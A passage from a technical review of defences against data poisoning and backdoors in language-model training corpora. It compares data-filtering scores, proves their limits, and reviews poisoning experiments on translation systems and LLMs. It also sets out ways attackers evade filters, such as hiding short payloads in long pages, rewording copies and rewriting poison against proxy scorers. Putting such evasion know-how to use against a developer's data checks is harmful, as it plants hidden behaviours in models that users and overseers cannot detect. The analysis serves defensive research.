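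Those corrupted labels were random, so no model could learn to predict them, whereas poisoned documents share a pattern that a model can learn. The held-out set is also not trusted, because it comes from the same source as the training data. If an attacker plants 250 documents in a pool and a developer holds out a tenth of it, about 25 of them end up in the held-out set. If the held-out model learns the backdoor from those 25, RHO-LOSS would give the remaining poison a high score as learnable and not yet learnt. If 25 documents are too few, RHO-LOSS would score the poison as noise.

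A developer could avoid this by training the second model on trusted text. Mindermann and colleagues suggest something similar, but to correct bias in the training data with an unbiased held-out set. They also warn that their score might neglect minority groups, because rare examples have a high loss under the held-out model too.

### Fine-tuning on the target

*CoLoR-Filter* is the closest descendant of the 2018 denoised score. Its derivation starts from the developer's goal, which is to find the set of documents S that makes some target text T most probable after training. By Bayes' rule,

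P(T | S) = P(S | T) × P(T) / P(S)

P(T) is the same whatever the developer selects, so the best S is the one whose own probability rises most when the model has also learnt from T. Estimating each probability with a single model, and treating documents as independent, gives a score for each document:

score(x) = log p_base(x) − log p_fine-tuned(x)

This score is Wang and colleagues' noise score without the source sentence, and lower is better. As in their method, the second model is a copy of the first, so the base model's errors tend to cancel out.

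In the experiments, the base model had 150 million parameters and had trained on 3.1 billion tokens of C4. One reference set was 25 million tokens of books, and the other was 7.4 million tokens of questions with correct answers from the training sets of eight multiple-choice tests. The researchers then trained a model of 1.2 billion parameters on the best-scoring text from C4. This model matched one trained on 25 billion randomly chosen tokens while using 25 times less data when the target was books, and 11 times less when the target was the tests.

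The saving in computation is smaller, because the two models must also process all the text that the filter rejects. For books, when the filter kept one sequence in 16, training on about 1.5 billion selected tokens worked as well as training on the 25 billion random ones. If one unit is the computation needed to run the small model over a billion tokens, training the base model took 9 units, scoring took 48 and training the final model took 25, for a total of 82. Training on random text took about 412 units, about five times as much. Scoring took the most computation of the three steps, but the developer can do it in advance and on many machines at once.

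At strict selection rates, the difference between the two models' losses also beat the fine-tuned model's loss alone, DSIR, and a version of RHO-LOSS adapted to the same target. This repeats the 2010 result that subtracting a general model helps. But the reference sets came from the same sources as the test material, and C4 had already been filtered. The experiments therefore show that the score finds text relevant to a target. They provide little evidence that it removes bad text, which was the purpose of the 2018 method it derives from.

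### Why a quality classifier estimates the same ratio

Developers filter most large corpora with a simpler tool, a quality classifier trained to tell reference text from pool text. They keep the documents that the classifier rates most likely to be reference text. This method involves no language model, but it still produces a likelihood ratio.

Let r be a document's probability under the reference distribution divided by its probability under the pool distribution. If the training examples are half reference text and half pool text, a perfect classifier gives the document the score

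s = r / (1 + r)

A document four times as probable in the reference set as in the pool has r = 4 and s = 0.8. Ranking documents by s gives the same order as ranking them by r, because s always rises with r. Xie and colleagues use the inverse formula, r = s / (1 − s), to turn classifier scores into importance weights. On their eight specialised tasks, the average score was about 83.2 with weights from classifiers and 83.8 with weights from counting. The difference is small given that results on some tasks varied by several points between runs.

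The best-known example is the DCLM classifier from *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a linear model whose only inputs are words and word pairs. Its positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of mostly machine-written instructions and answers, and from ELI5, a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. Its negative examples came from RefinedWeb, a web corpus that had already passed rule-based filters. Li and colleagues kept the highest-scoring 10% of the documents that reached the classifier. In total, their filters reduced a pool of 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion, 1.6% of the original.

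A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting dataset scored 64% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. That was 6.6 points above the previous best model trained on open data, with 40% less computation. In smaller runs, MMLU scores ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the filtering model. Human judgements of quality helped little in finding good training text.

Li and colleagues chose the positive examples that led to better models. These examples are a reference set but hardly a trusted one, since anyone can post on Reddit.

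The ratio can also produce odd rankings. In *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the same sources. It gave a score of 0% to an ordinary article about companies' donations during the Covid-19 pandemic and 100% to a string of patterns for recognising dates, full of backslashes. They call the second text noise, though it looks like part of some software documentation.

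Two examples from the designers of a rival filter don't show how common such errors are, but likelihood ratios would explain both. News is common in RefinedWeb and nearly absent from a set of questions and answers, so even well-written news has a low ratio. Code is fairly common in OpenHermes and rare in RefinedWeb, so text that looks like code has a high ratio.

### Better models that fit the reference text worse

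Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, tested whether a quality classifier finds more text like the reference set, as developers often say it does. They trained classifiers with several reference sets, used each one to filter a web corpus at different strictness levels, and trained models of 350 million parameters on what remained. They then measured the models' accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, and their cross-entropy on the reference set.

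As the filter became stricter, accuracy generally rose, while cross-entropy on the reference set fell and then rose again. With two of the reference sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool. ARC-Easy itself was the only reference set without this reversal.

This happens because r is a ratio. A document can have a high r because it is common in the reference set or because it is rare in the pool. In the earlier example, chatty posts make up half of the reference set but have a ratio of only 1, because they are equally common in the pool. A strict filter removes them all, in effect ignoring the part of the reference set that resembles the pool. The model then becomes better at explanations and worse at chatty posts, so its average fit to the reference set can decline.

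Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by sorting one reference set, KnowledgePile, into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter tightened, the models predicted the highest-scoring group better, while their loss on the lowest-scoring group rose sharply. The highest-scoring group was also closer to the test questions. Fine-tuning a larger model on that group alone improved its ARC-Easy score, but fine-tuning on the whole set did not.

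They also claim that filtered web text can be better training material than the reference set. To test this, they made a reference set large enough to train on by keeping the best 20% of the web corpus. A model trained directly on that set reached 50.1% accuracy. They then used the set as the reference for a second, much stricter filter, and a model trained on the text that passed reached 53.8%. This shows that filtering twice can beat filtering once, but it is weaker evidence about text that people have curated by hand, because the reference set was itself filtered web text.

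The findings are consistent with those of Xie and colleagues on similarity to the reference set. Xie and colleagues found that selections closer to the reference set's word statistics gave better results, with a correlation of 0.82, but their reference texts came from the test tasks themselves, as in the ARC-Easy exception. The two studies disagree on resampling. Xie and colleagues found that resampling worked better than a cutoff when the reference set was Wikipedia and books. In the later study, a cutoff gave better test accuracy than CRISP, another resampling method, when the reference set was a collection of instructions and answers. The studies used different models, tests and resampling methods, so neither result shows which is better in general.

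A filter based on r can therefore admit text that is unlike the trusted set, which is a problem for a developer worried about poison. Planted text is almost by definition rare in the pool, so the denominator of r is small. If the text also shares some surface features with the reference set, it may score very well.

### A filter without a reference set

Seo and colleagues designed their own filter as a cheap substitute for perplexity. It uses only the frequency of each token in the pool, which they call its prior. For each document they compute

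μ = the average of log p(token)

σ = the standard deviation of p(token)

Here p(token) is the token's share of all the tokens in the pool. Ordinary prose mixes common words like "the" with rarer ones like "president" in fairly stable proportions, so most documents have similar values of μ and σ. The filter discards the documents whose μ or σ is furthest from the median. An unusual μ tends to indicate blank space, strange symbols or a foreign language, and an unusual σ tends to indicate lists of words without sentences.

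They applied several filters to a corpus of about 6 billion tokens, kept half of it each time, and trained models of 1.5 billion parameters. DSIR and the classifier used Wikipedia and books as the reference set. The last column shows average accuracy on 20 tests, scaled so that 0 means guessing and 100 means no errors.

| Filter | Time to filter | Accuracy above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| No additional filter | none | 5.8 |
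| Quality classifier | 3.6 hours | 7.1 |
| DSIR | 4 hours | 7.6 |
| Perplexity | 216 GPU hours | 8.2 |
| Token frequencies | 0.25 hours | 9.2 |

All these models were barely better than guessing, so their order might change with more training. The time saving is certain, but μ and perplexity are only rough substitutes for each other. When each measure flagged a tenth of the documents, they agreed on about half of them.

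The filter ignores word order, so shuffling a document's words doesn't change its score. If an attacker takes a true sentence about which of two rivers is longer and swaps their names, the false sentence gets the same score.

The filter also discards any kind of text that is rare in the corpus. When Seo and colleagues added Chinese text amounting to 1% of an English corpus, the filter flagged nearly all of the Chinese as noise. When the share was above 20%, it flagged Chinese no more often than chance. They see this as an advantage because a model cannot learn a language from so little text. That may be true of a language, but Souly and colleagues' models learnt a backdoor from 250 documents.

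### The scores side by side

Like the translation filters, the newer methods were not designed with an adversary in mind. RHO-LOSS comes closest because it was meant to skip wrong labels, but those labels were accidental. The signs of the scores differ, as the last column shows.

| Method | What it compares | Do the two models share a starting point? | What a low score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy difference (2010) | Language models of the trusted set and the pool | No | Closer to the trusted set than to the pool; keep |
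| Denoised score (2018) | A translation model before and after fine-tuning on trusted pairs | Yes | Fine-tuning made the translation more probable; keep |
| DSIR | Word and word-pair counts in the reference set and the pool | No | More typical of the pool; unlikely to be drawn |
| RHO-LOSS | The model in training and a model of held-out data | No | Already learnt, unpredictable or unusual; skip |
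| *CoLoR-Filter* | A language model before and after fine-tuning on target text | Yes | Fine-tuning made the text more probable; keep |
| Quality classifier | Reference text and pool text, with one classifier | Only one model | More typical of the pool; discard |
| Token-frequency filter | A document's token frequencies and the pool's median | No trained model | Close to the median, so an ordinary mix of words; keep |

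## What the comparison can separate in principle

Most of the scores described so far estimate a likelihood ratio between the trusted set and the pool. Even with a perfect estimate of that ratio, a filter would miss some poison and remove some unpoisoned text. A simple model of the pool shows why.

### The pool as a mixture

Suppose the pool consists of common text, rare legitimate text and poison, with shares c, r and z that add up to 1. Let C(x), R(x) and Z(x) be the probabilities of drawing a document x from each part. The probability of drawing x from the whole pool is then

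P(x) = c × C(x) + r × R(x) + z × Z(x)

Suppose also that the trusted set contains only common text, so that its distribution is C. Dividing by C(x) gives the likelihood ratio

P(x) / C(x) = c + [r × R(x) + z × Z(x)] / C(x)

The cross-entropy difference is the logarithm of this ratio, divided by the document's length. A high ratio therefore means a high score, and the filter removes the document.

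By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, a test based on this likelihood ratio has the highest possible detection rate for any fixed rate of false alarms. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) applies the lemma to a pool that mixes trusted-type data with everything else, and proves that the best test of trusted data against the pool is also the best test of trusted data against everything else. This is because c is a constant in the formula above, so ranking documents by the whole ratio is the same as ranking them by the second term. A developer can therefore build the best test against everything else without a separate sample of it.

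But "everything else" includes rare legitimate text as well as poison. The developer can estimate C and P, which determine the sum r × R(x) + z × Z(x) but not how much each part contributes. A page in a rare dialect and a planted page can have the same ratio. The probability that somebody planted x is z × Z(x) / P(x), which nobody can compute without examples of the poison or assumptions about it. *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application* (2024) makes a similar point about whole samples, which is that without examples of the contaminant, detecting contamination reduces to testing whether two samples have the same distribution. A web crawl and a trusted set of encyclopedia articles have different distributions even if nobody has planted anything.

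The lemma's false alarm rate also covers only text like that in the trusted set. Suppose, in an invented example, that 97% of the clean pages in a pool are common text and 3% are rare, and that a filter removes 1% of the common pages and 80% of the rare ones. If the trusted set contains only common text, the false positive rate measured on it is 1%, but the rate on all clean pages is about 3.4%, and most of the clean pages removed are rare ones.

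This confusion would disappear if the trusted set were a random sample of all the legitimate text in the pool, with every rare kind in its true proportion. "Everything else" would then be poison alone. The filter would still have to be very precise, because poison is such a small share of the pool. Suppose a pool of 100 million pages contains 250 poisoned ones, and a filter lets through 100 more pages than the best possible filter would, or one in a million. If all 100 are poisoned, the filter misses an extra 40% of the poison. In general, Blanchard and colleagues proved that an excess error on the pool can be 1/z times as large on the poison, where z is the poisoned share of the pool. Here 1/z is 400,000.

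Collecting more text does not help if the number of planted pages stays the same. For n pages from the pool and a classifier of flexibility V, Blanchard and colleagues bound the excess share of missed poison by a multiple of

(1/z) × √(V ln n / n)

plus a similar term for the trusted sample. With V = 1 and 250 poisoned pages, the expression is about 170 for a pool of 100 million pages and about 580 for a billion. A share cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee is empty in both cases. It is a worst-case bound, however, and some poison looks so unlike honest text that a filter could find it anyway.

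### Five invented documents

The payload of a poisoned document is the part the attacker wants the model to learn, such as a trigger and the command that goes with it. The table gives invented cross-entropies, in bits per word, for five documents under two separately trained models. The filter removes any document with a difference above 0.5.

| Document (all figures invented) | Trusted model | Pool model | Difference | Result |
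|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary page | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.1 | Kept |
| Rare legitimate page | 4.6 | 3.9 | 0.7 | Removed |
| Random gibberish | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0.0 | Kept |
| Repeated payload that the pool model has learnt | 9.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 | Removed |
| Fluent false claim | 3.0 | 3.1 | −0.1 | Kept |

The filter removes one of the three bad documents and one of the two good ones. Raising the cutoff to 1 would keep the rare page and still remove the payload, though a page on a more obscure subject might have a difference of 2 and be removed. Lowering the cutoff wouldn't help with the gibberish or the false claim, because both have lower differences than the ordinary page, and any cutoff that removed them would remove that page too.

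Gibberish passes the filter because neither model can predict it, so their scores roughly cancel when subtracted. A filter that compared the true distributions, rather than the models' estimates of them, would reject gibberish, since random strings are more common in a poisoned pool than in trusted text. But if the attacker draws new random tokens for each document, the pool model has no repeated string to memorise. At most it could learn, from enough examples, that a run of random tokens tends to continue.

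The trusted model works better alone against this kind of poison. A cutoff of 5 on its cross-entropy would remove both the gibberish and the payload and keep the rare page. Blanchard and colleagues show that a one-model test like this is the best one when unwanted data is spread evenly over everything that trusted data could look like. They consider such an even spread very unlikely in general, but random tokens come close to it. The one-model test also penalises informative text for its rarer words, a fault that Moore and Lewis corrected. A loose cutoff on the trusted model's cross-entropy, used alongside the difference, would catch gibberish while removing little informative text.

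The false claim passes both tests. It has the vocabulary and style of an honest page, and in this example the trusted model assigns it a slightly higher probability than the pool model does.

### Whether the models have learnt the payload

The repeated payload scores so badly only because the pool model has learnt it. Blanchard and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which a single odd item among many normal ones looks normal, but many such odd items make the pool denser at that point than the trusted data would suggest.

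Whether the pool model is trained on enough copies depends on how its training data is chosen. Moore and Lewis used a random sample of the pool. A 1% sample would contain an average of 2.5 of 250 copies, and about 8% of such samples would contain none. The pool model's cross-entropy on the payload would then stay near 9.0, and the difference would stay near zero.

Repetition is also an unreliable sign of an attack. Software licences and cookie notices appear on very many unpoisoned pages, so a pool model learns them well, and they will score badly if the trusted set lacks them. An attacker can also reword every copy. In Hu and colleagues' varied software notes, the link between trigger and command was the main thing that recurred.

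A denoised model has a different weakness. It is a briefly fine-tuned copy of the pool model, so it keeps nearly everything the pool model learnt. If the pool model assigns the payload 2.0 bits per word, the denoised copy might assign it 2.1. The difference is then 0.1 instead of 7.0, and the payload passes the filter. If the pool model never learnt the payload, both models might assign it 9.0, and it also passes. The score changes only where fine-tuning changes the model's predictions, and fine-tuning on trusted text that never mentions the trigger is unlikely to change the predictions after the trigger much. This fits the experiments described earlier, in which some of Zhang and colleagues' backdoors survived post-training and Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor faded only slowly under further training on clean text.

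The shared starting point also protects rare legitimate text, for the same reason. If the pool model gives the rare page 3.9 and the denoised copy gives it 4.0, the page passes easily. This protection weakens when a filter keeps a fixed fraction of the pool, because only the order of the scores matters and a small difference can decide which pages it removes.

Under Wang and colleagues' definition of noise, the same sentence pair can count as clean early in the noisy model's training and as noisy later, when the model has less to learn from it. That makes sense for choosing what to train on next. But whether somebody planted a document is a fact about its origin, which does not change as a model improves.

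### A short payload in a long page

Dividing by length gives an attacker an easy way to hide. Suppose a payload of 20 words has a difference of 5 bits per word, and the attacker puts it in a page of 1,000 words whose other words have a difference of zero. The average for the page is

(20 × 5 + 980 × 0) / 1,000 = 0.1

which is the score of the ordinary page in the table. With a cutoff of 0.5, any page longer than 200 words would hide this payload.

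Leaving out the division does not solve the problem, because the filter would then confuse a short payload with an ordinary long page. The payload adds 100 bits to the total however long the page is, but an ordinary page of 1,000 words with an average difference of 0.1 bits per word also totals 100 bits.

A developer could instead score each stretch of 20 words separately and judge the page by its highest-scoring stretch. This payload would then stand out with a score of 5. But a page of 1,000 words has 50 such stretches, and each could cause a false alarm. If 1% of harmless stretches exceed the cutoff, and they do so independently, about 40% of harmless pages will have at least one. The cutoff would have to be much higher, and even then names, formulas and foreign-language quotations would produce false alarms. Removing only the suspicious stretch would discard less text than removing the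 whole page, but it could leave gaps in harmless documents.

### Rare poison in a large pool

Suppose a filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and a pool of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones. The filter removes 225 of the poisoned documents and about a million clean ones, or about 4,400 clean documents for each poisoned one it removes.

This trade-off can be acceptable. Developers already discard most of a web crawl (Li and colleagues kept 1.6% of theirs), and losing a random 1% of the clean pages would hardly matter. The remaining 25 poisoned documents are also far fewer than the 100 that were too few for Souly and colleagues' attack to work.

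The loss matters more if it isn't random. The million wrongly flagged pages could include all the pool's text in several minor languages or on several specialist subjects, without changing the overall false positive rate of 1%. The ratio also matters if a developer wants to use the filter as an alarm, because a flag is very weak evidence that a particular page is poisoned. Someone who spent one minute on each flagged page would need about eight working years to check them all, and would find 225 poisoned pages if they recognised every one.

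An attacker can also respond by planting more documents, because the number that a filter with fixed recall misses grows in proportion. Whether this is practical depends on where the attacker publishes. Generating ten times as many pages for the attacker's own websites may take little money or effort, but that many more edits to an encyclopedia would have to get past its volunteers. Filtering is most useful where each planted document takes the attacker some money or effort. Exact copies also become easier to spot as their number grows, since a 1% sample of the pool would contain about 25 of 2,500 copies, but the attacker can remove much of that risk by rewording them.

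The 90% also applies only to the poison on which the developer measured it. An attacker who can guess roughly what the trusted set contains, which is easy when it is Wikipedia, can train their own similar scoring models and rewrite their documents until they pass.

### Backdoors as ordinary features

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that without assumptions about the data or the attack, no detection method can distinguish a backdoor trigger from an ordinary feature of the data.

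They made the case with image classifiers. In one demonstration, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The altered pictures were still more or less realistic pictures of cats, and they kept their correct labels. The trained model was then more likely to label other things as "cat" when they had hats on. In another demonstration, adding a tennis ball to a picture was enough to make a model trained on unaltered ImageNet predict "tennis ball". The ball is a backdoor trigger by most definitions, even though nobody planted it in the training data.

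These are examples, not a theorem, and the paper's formal results concern a particular detection method that relies on an extra assumption. Still, the examples make it hard to see how a detector could work without any such assumption. If it flags hats, it should also flag many harmless features, and if it ignores hats, it misses the attack.

Khaddaj and colleagues then sorted existing defences by what they take for granted.

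| Assumption behind the defence | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples stand apart from clean ones in the model's internal representation | An attacker who knows the defence can make them blend in |
| The trigger has a certain shape or size | The attacker chooses another kind, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not help the model with clean ones | Carefully made poison with correct labels can help |
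| Features found in many examples are enough for a good model | Many useful features occur in only a few examples |

The last row describes the problem of rare legitimate text. Defences based on that assumption limit the influence of any small group of examples, which can guarantee that a small number of poisoned examples will not change a model's answer. The model therefore also learns less from legitimate examples of rare things. Khaddaj and colleagues report that such guarantees cover only a limited number of poisoned examples if the model is to stay competitive.

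The argument also applies to text, where it is probably stronger, because an attacker has to edit a hat into a photograph but can write a fluent sentence from scratch. The file path that Hu and colleagues used as a trigger is ordinary in software writing, as a hat is in photographs. A genuine note telling users to install a tool from a new address can be identical to a fake one except for the address. Which note is harmful depends on who controls that address, and no score computed from the words alone can determine this.

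A filter with a trusted set relies on the assumption that planted text resembles the trusted set less than clean text does. Because it needs this assumption, it does not contradict the argument. The assumption is closest to the first row of the table and can fail in the same way.

Khaddaj and colleagues' own solution is much harder to transfer. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. To define strength, let g(k) be the model's average performance on examples with a certain feature when the training set contains exactly k examples with it. The strength of the feature at k is

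s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example helps. An effective backdoor must be strong at some point, because the model starts out unable to respond to the trigger and ends up responding reliably.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 in eight settings, with between 1.5% and 10% of the pictures poisoned. For each setting they trained 100,000 models on random subsets of the data to estimate how each picture affected the others. They then removed the most suspicious 10% of the pictures (20% in one setting) and trained a new model. Accuracy on pictures with the trigger ranged from 11% to 76% before the removal and from 83% to 85% after it. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

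Nobody can pretrain 100,000 language models to check a corpus, so a developer would need a way to estimate strength that takes far less compute. The assumption that a backdoor is the strongest feature is also doubtful for web text. Khaddaj and colleagues mention a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because each new picture of it rapidly improves the model's accuracy on that breed. A corpus of billions of pages has a great many subjects that only a few hundred documents cover, and one more document on any of them may improve the model a lot on that subject. A search for the strongest feature would probably find many of these subjects before it found a backdoor.

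### What a few verified documents buy

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) gives a more hopeful mathematical result about trusted sets. In its "semi-verified" model, a learner receives a dataset in which a share α of the points come from a good distribution. An adversary who has seen the good points may choose all the others. The learner also receives a small number of verified points from the same good distribution. Unlike most earlier work, the paper allows α to be below one half, so most of the data can be bad.

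With so much bad data, the untrusted points alone are not enough to determine the right answer. If half of them cluster around one average and half around another, no algorithm can tell which cluster is the good one. But an algorithm can produce a short list of roughly 1/α candidate answers, at least one of which is nearly right. The verified points can then be used to choose from the list, and the number required grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. This works because bad data that resembles the good data shifts the average only a little, while bad data that differs a lot forms a separate cluster.

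For some problems a single verified point is enough. Charikar and colleagues prove this for fitting exponential families, a class of probability models that includes simple word-frequency models. The expected excess cross-entropy of the fitted model is at most a constant times

σ × r / √α

where σ bounds how widely the good data spreads in any direction and r is the size of the correct parameters (not the share of rare text). The guarantee is a coarse one. To estimate an average to within a certain fraction of the data's spread in its k-th widest direction, a learner needs at least (k − 2) / log₂(1/α) verified points. If half the data is good, getting that close for the 1,002nd direction takes at least 1,000 of them. Later work has tried to get more accuracy from few trusted points. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) studies how to make the lists of candidates more precise,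 and cites the best achievable error rates for semi-verified learning as a question that earlier researchers had left open.

Little of this carries over to pretraining. The proofs require a convex training objective, which means roughly that any local minimum of the error is also the global minimum, and a neural network's objective is not convex. A word-frequency model like the one in DSIR meets this condition better. But Charikar and colleagues also require the verified points to come from the same distribution as the good data, and Wikipedia is not a random sample of the honest web. To meet this requirement, a developer would have to draw pages from the pool at random, check each one and keep all the honest ones, however odd. Even then, a kind of text that makes up one page in 10,000 would have about a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000.

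Their guarantee does not protect rare text either. The algorithm fits separate parameters to every data point, with a penalty that pulls them together. It then reduces the weight of any point that it cannot fit well with an average of many other points' parameters. This assumes that a good point resembles many others, which is not true of a page in a rare dialect. The proof ensures only that the good points keep at least half their total weight, so the algorithm could discard every rare page and still satisfy the guarantee.

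The most serious obstacle is that the guarantee concerns average error on good data, which a backdoor hardly affects. Suppose the trigger occurs in one good document in a billion, and the backdoor raises the model's cross-entropy on that document by 20 bits per word. If documents are of equal length, the average rises by only 0.00000002 bits per word, so a model with a working backdoor can still easily meet the guarantee. The bound is also loose for pools that are almost entirely clean, because it does not shrink to zero as bad data becomes rarer. Charikar and colleagues note that some earlier methods do better on such pools, but the guarantees for those methods also concern average error.

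The theory fits planted beliefs on narrow subjects better. Poison that makes up a few millionths of the pool may still make up most of the pool's pages about one obscure product. If there are 40 honest pages about the product and 250 planted ones, α is about 14% for that subject, and counting pages would favour the attacker. With one verified page about the product, the developer could tell which account to believe, but they would have to know in advance that this product needed one.

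## Experiments with planted poison

No one appears to have published an experiment on removing planted poison from a pretraining pool using cross-entropy difference, DSIR, RHO-LOSS or CoLoR-Filter, although a thorough literature search might find one. Researchers have tested related filters, mostly on the much smaller datasets used for fine-tuning.

Those tests cover parts of the question. A perplexity filter scores text with one language model, so its results show roughly how the first term of H_I(s) − H_N(s) would perform with a general model in place of the trusted one. They don't show the effect of the pool model, which may have learnt the poison from repeated copies. A quality classifier trained on reference text and pool text estimates the same likelihood ratio as the difference, so its results are more informative. Filters that check a training example against a second model's answer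 resemble the denoised score of 2018 and, like the original version of that score, need both an input and an output.

The share of poison also makes these results hard to apply to pretraining. In the fine-tuning experiments below, poison made up 0.25% to 5% of the data, and the datasets were small enough that a person could often check the flagged examples by hand. In a web-scale pool, poison is so rare that nearly everything a filter flags would be clean.

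### Mistranslations on web pages

The translation filters of 2018 were meant to catch accidental errors. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, tested whether a filter for such errors also stops deliberate ones. One of their attacks aimed to make a German–English system translate the German for "help refugees" as "stop refugees". Each poisoned pair was an accurate translation apart from that phrase.

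Xu and colleagues downloaded 48 pairs of German and English news pages from the website of the UN Refugee Agency, added poisoned pairs to their copies, and ran Bitextor on the result. Bitextor is the software used to build Paracrawl, the corpus on which the 2018 denoising study tested its score. It matches sentences across the two languages and passes the pairs to a filter called Bicleaner, which uses a trained regression model to rate how likely each pair is to be a real translation. They set a strict cutoff for this rating. As a control, they repeated the test with correct translations of the same phrase.

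| English sentence length | Poisoned pairs that passed | Correct pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 3–10 words | 40.3% | 47.9% |
| 20–30 words | 47.9% | 55.5% |
| 50–97 words | 17.3% | 23.6% |
| Average | 35.2% | 42.3% |

Bitextor therefore had a recall of about 65% and a false positive rate of about 58%. Discarding 58% of the pairs at random would have removed about 58% of the poison, so Bitextor did only slightly better than chance. With only 48 pairs in each length group, some of that small advantage could be luck.

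Xu and colleagues explain that existing filters look for low-quality translations, and a good translation with one wrong word still rates highly by most measures. Poisoned pairs were 27% less likely than correct ones to pass in the group with the longest sentences and about 15% less likely in the other two, which doesn't support their suggestion that the error is hardest to notice in long sentences. A filter that compares two translation models might do better, since nothing in the German sentence corresponds to "stop", but Xu and colleagues did not test one.

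To see how much poison an attack needs, researchers used 29.6 million sentence pairs to retrain the German–English system that had won a 2019 translation competition. They tried to make it turn "immigrant" into "illegal immigrant". The training data contained 6,356 correct translations of the word. With 512 poisoned pairs, under 1% of the test sentences came out wrong. The share rose to 16% with 1,024 pairs and 87% with 4,096. In smaller experiments with no correct translations of the word in the corpus, a few dozen poisoned pairs were enough. A developer can therefore protect a particular phrase by adding verified translations of it, but has to know which phrase to protect.

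The poison also improved the system's translations of related sentences, including those that contained the target word. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the extra text on the subject, and warn that the improvement could lead a developer to trust the poisoned source more. The same warning applies to any method that selects data for its usefulness, such as DSIR, *CoLoR-Filter* and the DCLM classifier, because a poisoned document can be useful and still be unsafe.

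Fine-tuning on clean data worked much better than filtering. Xu and colleagues trained systems with up to 8,192 poisoned pairs, fine-tuned them on a clean corpus, and found that the attack's average success rate never exceeded 3%. The clean corpus contained the target word with its correct translation, so it directly contradicted the poison. Ordinary post-training data would not contain an attacker's secret trigger, which may explain why some of the backdoors planted by Zhang and colleagues survived post-training.

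### Poison in text without a translation

Developers also train translation systems on text in one language. In a method called back-translation, they translate English sentences into German by machine and train on the resulting pairs. In *Putting words into the system's mouth*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) planted poisoned sentences in this English text. (This is a different Wang from the one in the 2018 denoising study.) The setting is closer to pretraining because the planted sentence comes without a human translation to check it against.

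The poisoned sentences put an insult or a false description next to a name, as in "dopey Albert Einstein". In an experiment with 5 million translated pairs and 5 million English sentences, the more effective of two attacks worked with 1,024 poisoned sentences, or about 0.02% of the English text. The system's overall translation quality stayed about the same.

The team did not test a filter. They thought a sentiment analyser, a language model or a grammar checker was unlikely to find such sentences with high precision, especially if the developer did not know the target. Instead, they gave the clean human translations more weight by repeating them during training. In their smaller setting, enough repetition gave partial protection but lowered translation quality by more than 2 BLEU. When they repeated the clean pairs eight times in the larger setting, the more effective attack still succeeded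 on 43% of the test sentences.

Most of the lost quality came from a mismatch between the clean pairs and the test text, not from poison. The clean pairs came from transcripts of talks, while the test text was news, so repeating them made the system better suited to talks. A system trained on the clean pairs alone scored 18.9, considerably worse than the defended one. The clean text was reliable but too narrow, and such narrowness is also the main risk of filtering a web crawl with a small trusted set.

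### Perplexity under one model

*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) describes an early test of perplexity filtering, on training data for a classifier that labels opinions as positive or negative. The defender inspects the examples with the highest perplexity by hand and removes any that look poisoned. This quickly finds some of the poison, but finding most of it requires inspecting large portions of the training data. Stopping training early gave moderate protection without any knowledge of the attack, but made the classifier somewhat less accurate.

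Later poison contained even less that a perplexity filter could detect. *PoisonedParrot* (Panaitescu-Liess, Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2025) studied an attack that makes a model reproduce a copyrighted passage that is not in its training data. A dishonest copyright holder could use the output as false evidence that the developer had trained on the passage. Each poisoned example is an ordinary paragraph, written by a language model, that contains a few consecutive words from the passage. Together, the examples cover the whole passage.

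Researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 32-word extracts from books, with poison making up 2% of the data. The effect was comparable to planting 30 or 40 complete copies of the passage. They then measured every extract's perplexity under a separate model and tried a range of cutoffs. Any cutoff that removed most of the poison also removed most of the clean extracts. The result held with other random seeds and a second scoring model.

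In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) studied models that learn from poisoned data to advertise a product or insert a link in otherwise normal answers. Smaller models trained on their output then learn to do the same. The planted text had a lower perplexity than the clean text. In one setting, 25 poisoned examples, 0.25% of the fine-tuning data, caused the first model to insert an advertisement in 69% of its answers on the chosen task. A smaller model trained on those answers did so 77% of the time.

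The planted answers had an average perplexity of 7.8 (a cross-entropy of about 3.0 bits per token), and the benign ones 14.1 (about 3.8 bits). A filter that discards high-perplexity text would therefore tend to discard benign answers first. The developer might instead discard unusually predictable text, but this would also remove plain, well-written answers, which developers often want. Chaudhari and colleagues report only averages, so their results can't be used to calculate the recall or false positive rate of either filter.

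Cross-entropy difference would not give such an advertisement a better score for being bland, but the advertisement would probably still score near zero, like an ordinary page, and pass the filter.

Chaudhari and colleagues also tried more specific detectors. A toxicity classifier found no toxicity in either the planted or the clean answers. A tool that measures negative language rated clean answers as negative more often (61%) than planted ones (33%). A language model with 32 billion parameters, asked to score examples for bias from 1 to 10, gave the planted answers about the same scores as clean text from other tasks. These detectors look for offensive or slanted language, which a polite recommendation of a shop doesn't contain.

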